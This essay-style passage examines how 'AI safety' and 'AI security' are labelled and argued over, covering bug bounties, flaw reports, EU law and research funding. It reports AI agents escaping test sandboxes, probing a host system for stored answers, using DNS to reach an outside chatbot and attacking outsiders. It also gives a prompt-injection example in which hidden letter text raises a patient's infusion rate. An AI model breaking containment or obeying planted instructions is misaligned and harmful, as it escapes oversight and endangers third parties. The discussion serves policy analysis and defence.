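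Many security specialists saw a familiar failure to isolate dangerous software. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, said his team had seen something similar in 2019. A prototype agent on his co-founder's home network found the control page of a sound card, looked up the default password online and logged in. A badly configured firewall then let it scan systems outside the network. He accused the leading AI companies of "fear-mongering" that makes experienced practitioners roll their eyes.

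Some evidence supports the charge of carelessness. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), experts attributed the incidents to preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built. According to Green's *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), after OpenAI's agents crashed a server in early July, the company's security team rebuilt it without patching an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks.

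AI safety advocates saw the same events as a sign of worse to come. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes them as the kind of "warning shot" that advocates had long worried about. They argue that better isolation doesn't fix the underlying problem, because agents keep looking for ways out, they are getting more capable, and people want to give them more access to real systems. Green reports that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after catching an agent using DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot.

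The security specialists' stories support some of this. Evan Peña, of the security company Armadin, told Axios about an agent that was given a simple exercise and tried to break out of the machine hosting it, because the answer might be stored on the underlying system. "The thing's relentless," he said. His team added guardrails, rules of engagement and context to keep agents in bounds. An alignment researcher would recognise the problem and part of the remedy. Peña and Antani also recommend treating agents as insider threats, limiting their permissions and logging everything they do, which is similar to what AI control researchers do.

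Not all security experts share Antani's view. One interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) said the incidents showed that even the leading companies "cannot guarantee model alignment in all scenarios". Both sides also have something to gain, because Antani and Peña sell security products, and AI safety organisations attract attention and donations when people fear AI.

The two sides therefore disagree less about what happened than about what was new, who was to blame and whose judgement should count. Whose judgement counts can affect whether a model is banned. In June 2026, about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the US government to reverse a ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). They argued that the ban disarmed defenders while a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, filled the gap with its own model. Someone who asks only whether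 a model could help attackers may want to ban it, while a defender who expects attackers to get a similar model anyway may want it released.

The Hugging Face attack set off the same argument about open models, which anyone can download. Perrigo reports that AI safety advocates consider them especially worrying because users can sometimes remove the guardrails and nobody can recall a model once it is public. But within days of the news, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open AI tools for cyber defence. Whether the benefit to defenders outweighs the danger is a judgement about tolerable risk. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, that judgement depends on the values of society, so expertise in alignment or network defence does not settle it.

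In October, 420 scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Dan Boneh, signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). The letter rejects the choice between the two readings and asks for both more alignment research and stronger isolation. For now, the signatories want organisations to keep models with hacking skills off the internet by default. They want any model that is connected to be allowed to do only what people can predict it will do safely, which is currently not much.

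### Where a flaw report goes

Suppose a pharmacist finds two problems with a hospital's AI infusion agent. Hidden text in a referral letter can make the agent raise a patient's infusion rate. The agent also uses a formula for adults when the patient is a child. She decides to report both.

The hidden text is easier to report than the wrong formula. The CVE Program, which assigns the identification numbers that engineers worldwide use for known software vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker who plants text in a letter exploits a weakness to change the rate, which harms integrity. The wrong formula can hurt a child without anyone exploiting it, so it falls outside the definition, though it may be more dangerous.

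AI companies' reward schemes started with a similar limit. When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in April 2023, it offered between $200 and $20,000 for security bugs but excluded harmful answers from its models. It explained that model safety problems are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly, and asked people to report them through a different form. OpenAI clearly distinguished safety from security but paid only for security reports.

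Its technical reason was fair. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, a 2026 essay by the founder of the Australian company Mileva Security Labs, gives the example of a data leak. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually patch the leak. If a model leaks information from its training data, the developer may have to retrain it, change its instructions or accept the risk. Reports of such flaws are no less valuable, but a reward scheme for them is harder to run because it is less clear when two reports describe the same flaw or when the company has fixed it.

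Companies later extended the rewards to some harmful answers. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that defeats a model's refusals across many requests, in areas such as weapons and cyberattacks. The bounty covered only harmful answers obtained by defeating a safeguard, so the pharmacist's formula would still not have qualified.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a common "flaw" report for general-purpose AI, covering safety, security and other unwanted effects. It calls for companies to accept a broad range of reports and to promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules. It also calls for a way to pass reports on to everyone affected, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's.

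This would spare the pharmacist from classifying her discoveries before anyone will read them. The recipient would still have to separate them. The company may need to keep the hidden-text attack confidential until it has a defence, but other hospitals should be told about the children's formula at once. The formula may also be the responsibility of the firm that built the agent rather than the company that trained the model. A common form would work best with questions about who could be hurt, in what setting, and whether the harm requires an attacker, with the label assigned later.

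The scientists' open letter shows how the wording of a reporting rule can leave gaps. It proposes requiring organisations to report "security incidents involving containment failure" to a new international body, which would eventually make them public. This wording clearly covers the attack on Hugging Face, but it may not cover the British institute's test, in which agents attacked real people without escaping from anything. A rule requiring reports of any unauthorised action against an outsider would cover both.

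Separate channels also have drawbacks. OpenAI's missed warning about its agents' message board is one of the few cases in which poor communication between teams plausibly made an incident worse. But calling both teams "safety" or both "security" would not have got the information from one to the other.

### When a test reaches the real world

In European law, "research" may be the decisive label. The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI systems and models before a company puts them on the market or into service, so developers can experiment without going through procedures designed for finished products. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions".

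It is unclear whether an agent that breaks out of a test falls within that limit. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. A developer could argue that it planned a laboratory test and that the escape was an accident, so the exemption still applies. A regulator could answer that a test has left the laboratory once an agent enters someone else's database, whatever the developer planned. The developer has the stronger argument on the wording, since the definition describes a purpose and nobody intended to gather data from that database, but the regulator's reading better fits the limit's aim of protecting people outside the experiment.

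The answer could also differ from model to model. A company testing a model already on sale cannot rely on the exemption as easily as one testing a research model it has never released, even if both agents do the same damage to a third party whose database they enter.

A company whose research is exempt from the Act would still have to comply with other EU law, including data protection, because the exemption requires it. But the EU's rules on computer crime are aimed at people who intentionally gain access without permission, so a company whose agent broke in against its wishes may not have committed that offence. Dividing cases by human intent, as many engineers do to separate safety from security, therefore leaves a gap in the law here. One remedy would be to require companies to report and repair damage based only on what their systems did.

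### Has the money moved?

Changing a label can shift money between problems, or it can rename work that would have continued anyway. Totals by label do not distinguish the two. Take an invented funder that spends £10 million a year:

| Project | Label in 2024 | Label in 2026 | Spending in 2024 | Spending in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching agents to give up on impossible tasks | Safety | Security | £4 million | £4 million |
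| Studying bias in hiring software | Safety | Safety | £3 million | £1 million |
| Protecting models from theft | Security | Security | £3 million | £5 million |

A funder moves £2 million from work on bias to work on theft, and relabels its largest project, worth £4 million, from "safety" to "security". Its reported spending on safety falls from £7 million to £1 million and its reported spending on security rises from £3 million to £9 million, so £6 million appears to have moved. To find the actual change, an auditor has to read the project descriptions and classify both years by the same rules.

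Albergotti mentions one example of relabelling: Google moved 90% of the Responsible Innovation Team, an AI ethics group, into its Trust and Safety team. The move alone does not show whether the staff's work changed. In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, a consultant found that most organisations would not pay to discuss highly capable AI or long-term safety, but would pay for help with privacy, regulation and damage to their reputation. These were often "different manifestations of the same underlying problem", so the consultant acted as a translator between AI safety researchers and corporate security teams. In this one person's experience, describing AI risk work in different words brought it funding.

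The founder of Mileva, however, fears that a change of words will draw attention and investment away from protecting AI systems from attack. She distinguishes this meaning of "AI security" from two others: using AI for attack or defence, and stopping foreign governments from stealing models from the leading AI companies. She finds that people in AI safety usually mean the last of these. Better security on a company's servers would not stop a hospital's AI agent from obeying hidden text in a letter.

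Her distinction is useful, and funders who announce an "AI security" programme should state which of the three they mean. But she describes the funding shift she fears only as a risk, and she gives no spending figures. Protecting models from theft could also deserve more money, in which case the shift would be sensible rather than confused.

Counts of research have similar limits. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that AI safety made up about 2% of AI research, with roughly 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. It used an automated classifier to identify them, so the total depends on what the classifier labels as safety. A paper on how to defend a model against hidden text might count as safety in one survey, as security in another and as both in a third. Adding the surveys' totals would then count it more than once, and comparing them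 could show a gap caused only by their different definitions.

None of this evidence shows that confusing the words has caused anyone to misallocate money. Showing that would require an example of a funder that meant to pay for one kind of work but paid for another because of the label. The British institute is not such a case, because ministers announced that it would stop looking at bias, so they understood what they were deciding, even if the decision was wrong.

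### The case for a broad label

A vague label can bring together people who would achieve little separately, a benefit that people who want precise terms can underestimate. Nelson argues that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy, and that the broader American approach of 2024 had bipartisan support on issues such as fraud against the elderly. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* compares AI with climate change, where a very mixed movement holds together because its members share the goal of slowing and reversing global warming.

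In AI, by comparison, Transformer finds little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, neighbours protesting against a data centre and researchers who study the singularity. Many people doubt that these groups could agree on a single aim, and sharing a word does not give them one. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects that need different names. He suspected people who study bias of broadening "safety" to kill off work on preventing extinction. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, advised people worried about deepfakes to talk about deepfakes.

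Albergotti also reported a fear that "AI safety" would come to mean what American conservatives call "woke AI", so that disputes about image generators would endanger work on the risk of biological weapons. The changes at the American institute a year later make that fear look reasonable. But the term can also attract political criticism when its meaning is narrow. In September 2026, Matthew Petti argued in Reason that the "AI safety" movement was making AI less safe by keeping the technology in a few hands. He was criticizing the original, narrow concern with superintelligence.

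Work that fits under more than one label is more likely to survive when one of them falls out of favour. Alignment research continued at the British institute after it dropped "safety" from its name, partly because ministers could present models that act on their own as a threat to security. Bias research was harder to present that way and had to be done elsewhere. But each new label brings its own expectations. An alignment team funded for national security, for example, may find it harder to publish its results or share them with foreign colleagues.

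An institute with a broad public name can still use precise terms for its work. Lin and colleagues argue that separate definitions let officials write separate rules, with testing before release for accidents, and cybersecurity standards and incident response for attacks. An institute can be similarly specific in its job descriptions, grant calls and reports by naming each problem it works on, such as models that help with weapons or agents that ignore their limits. A minister who renames the institute would then have to decide separately whether to stop any of that work.
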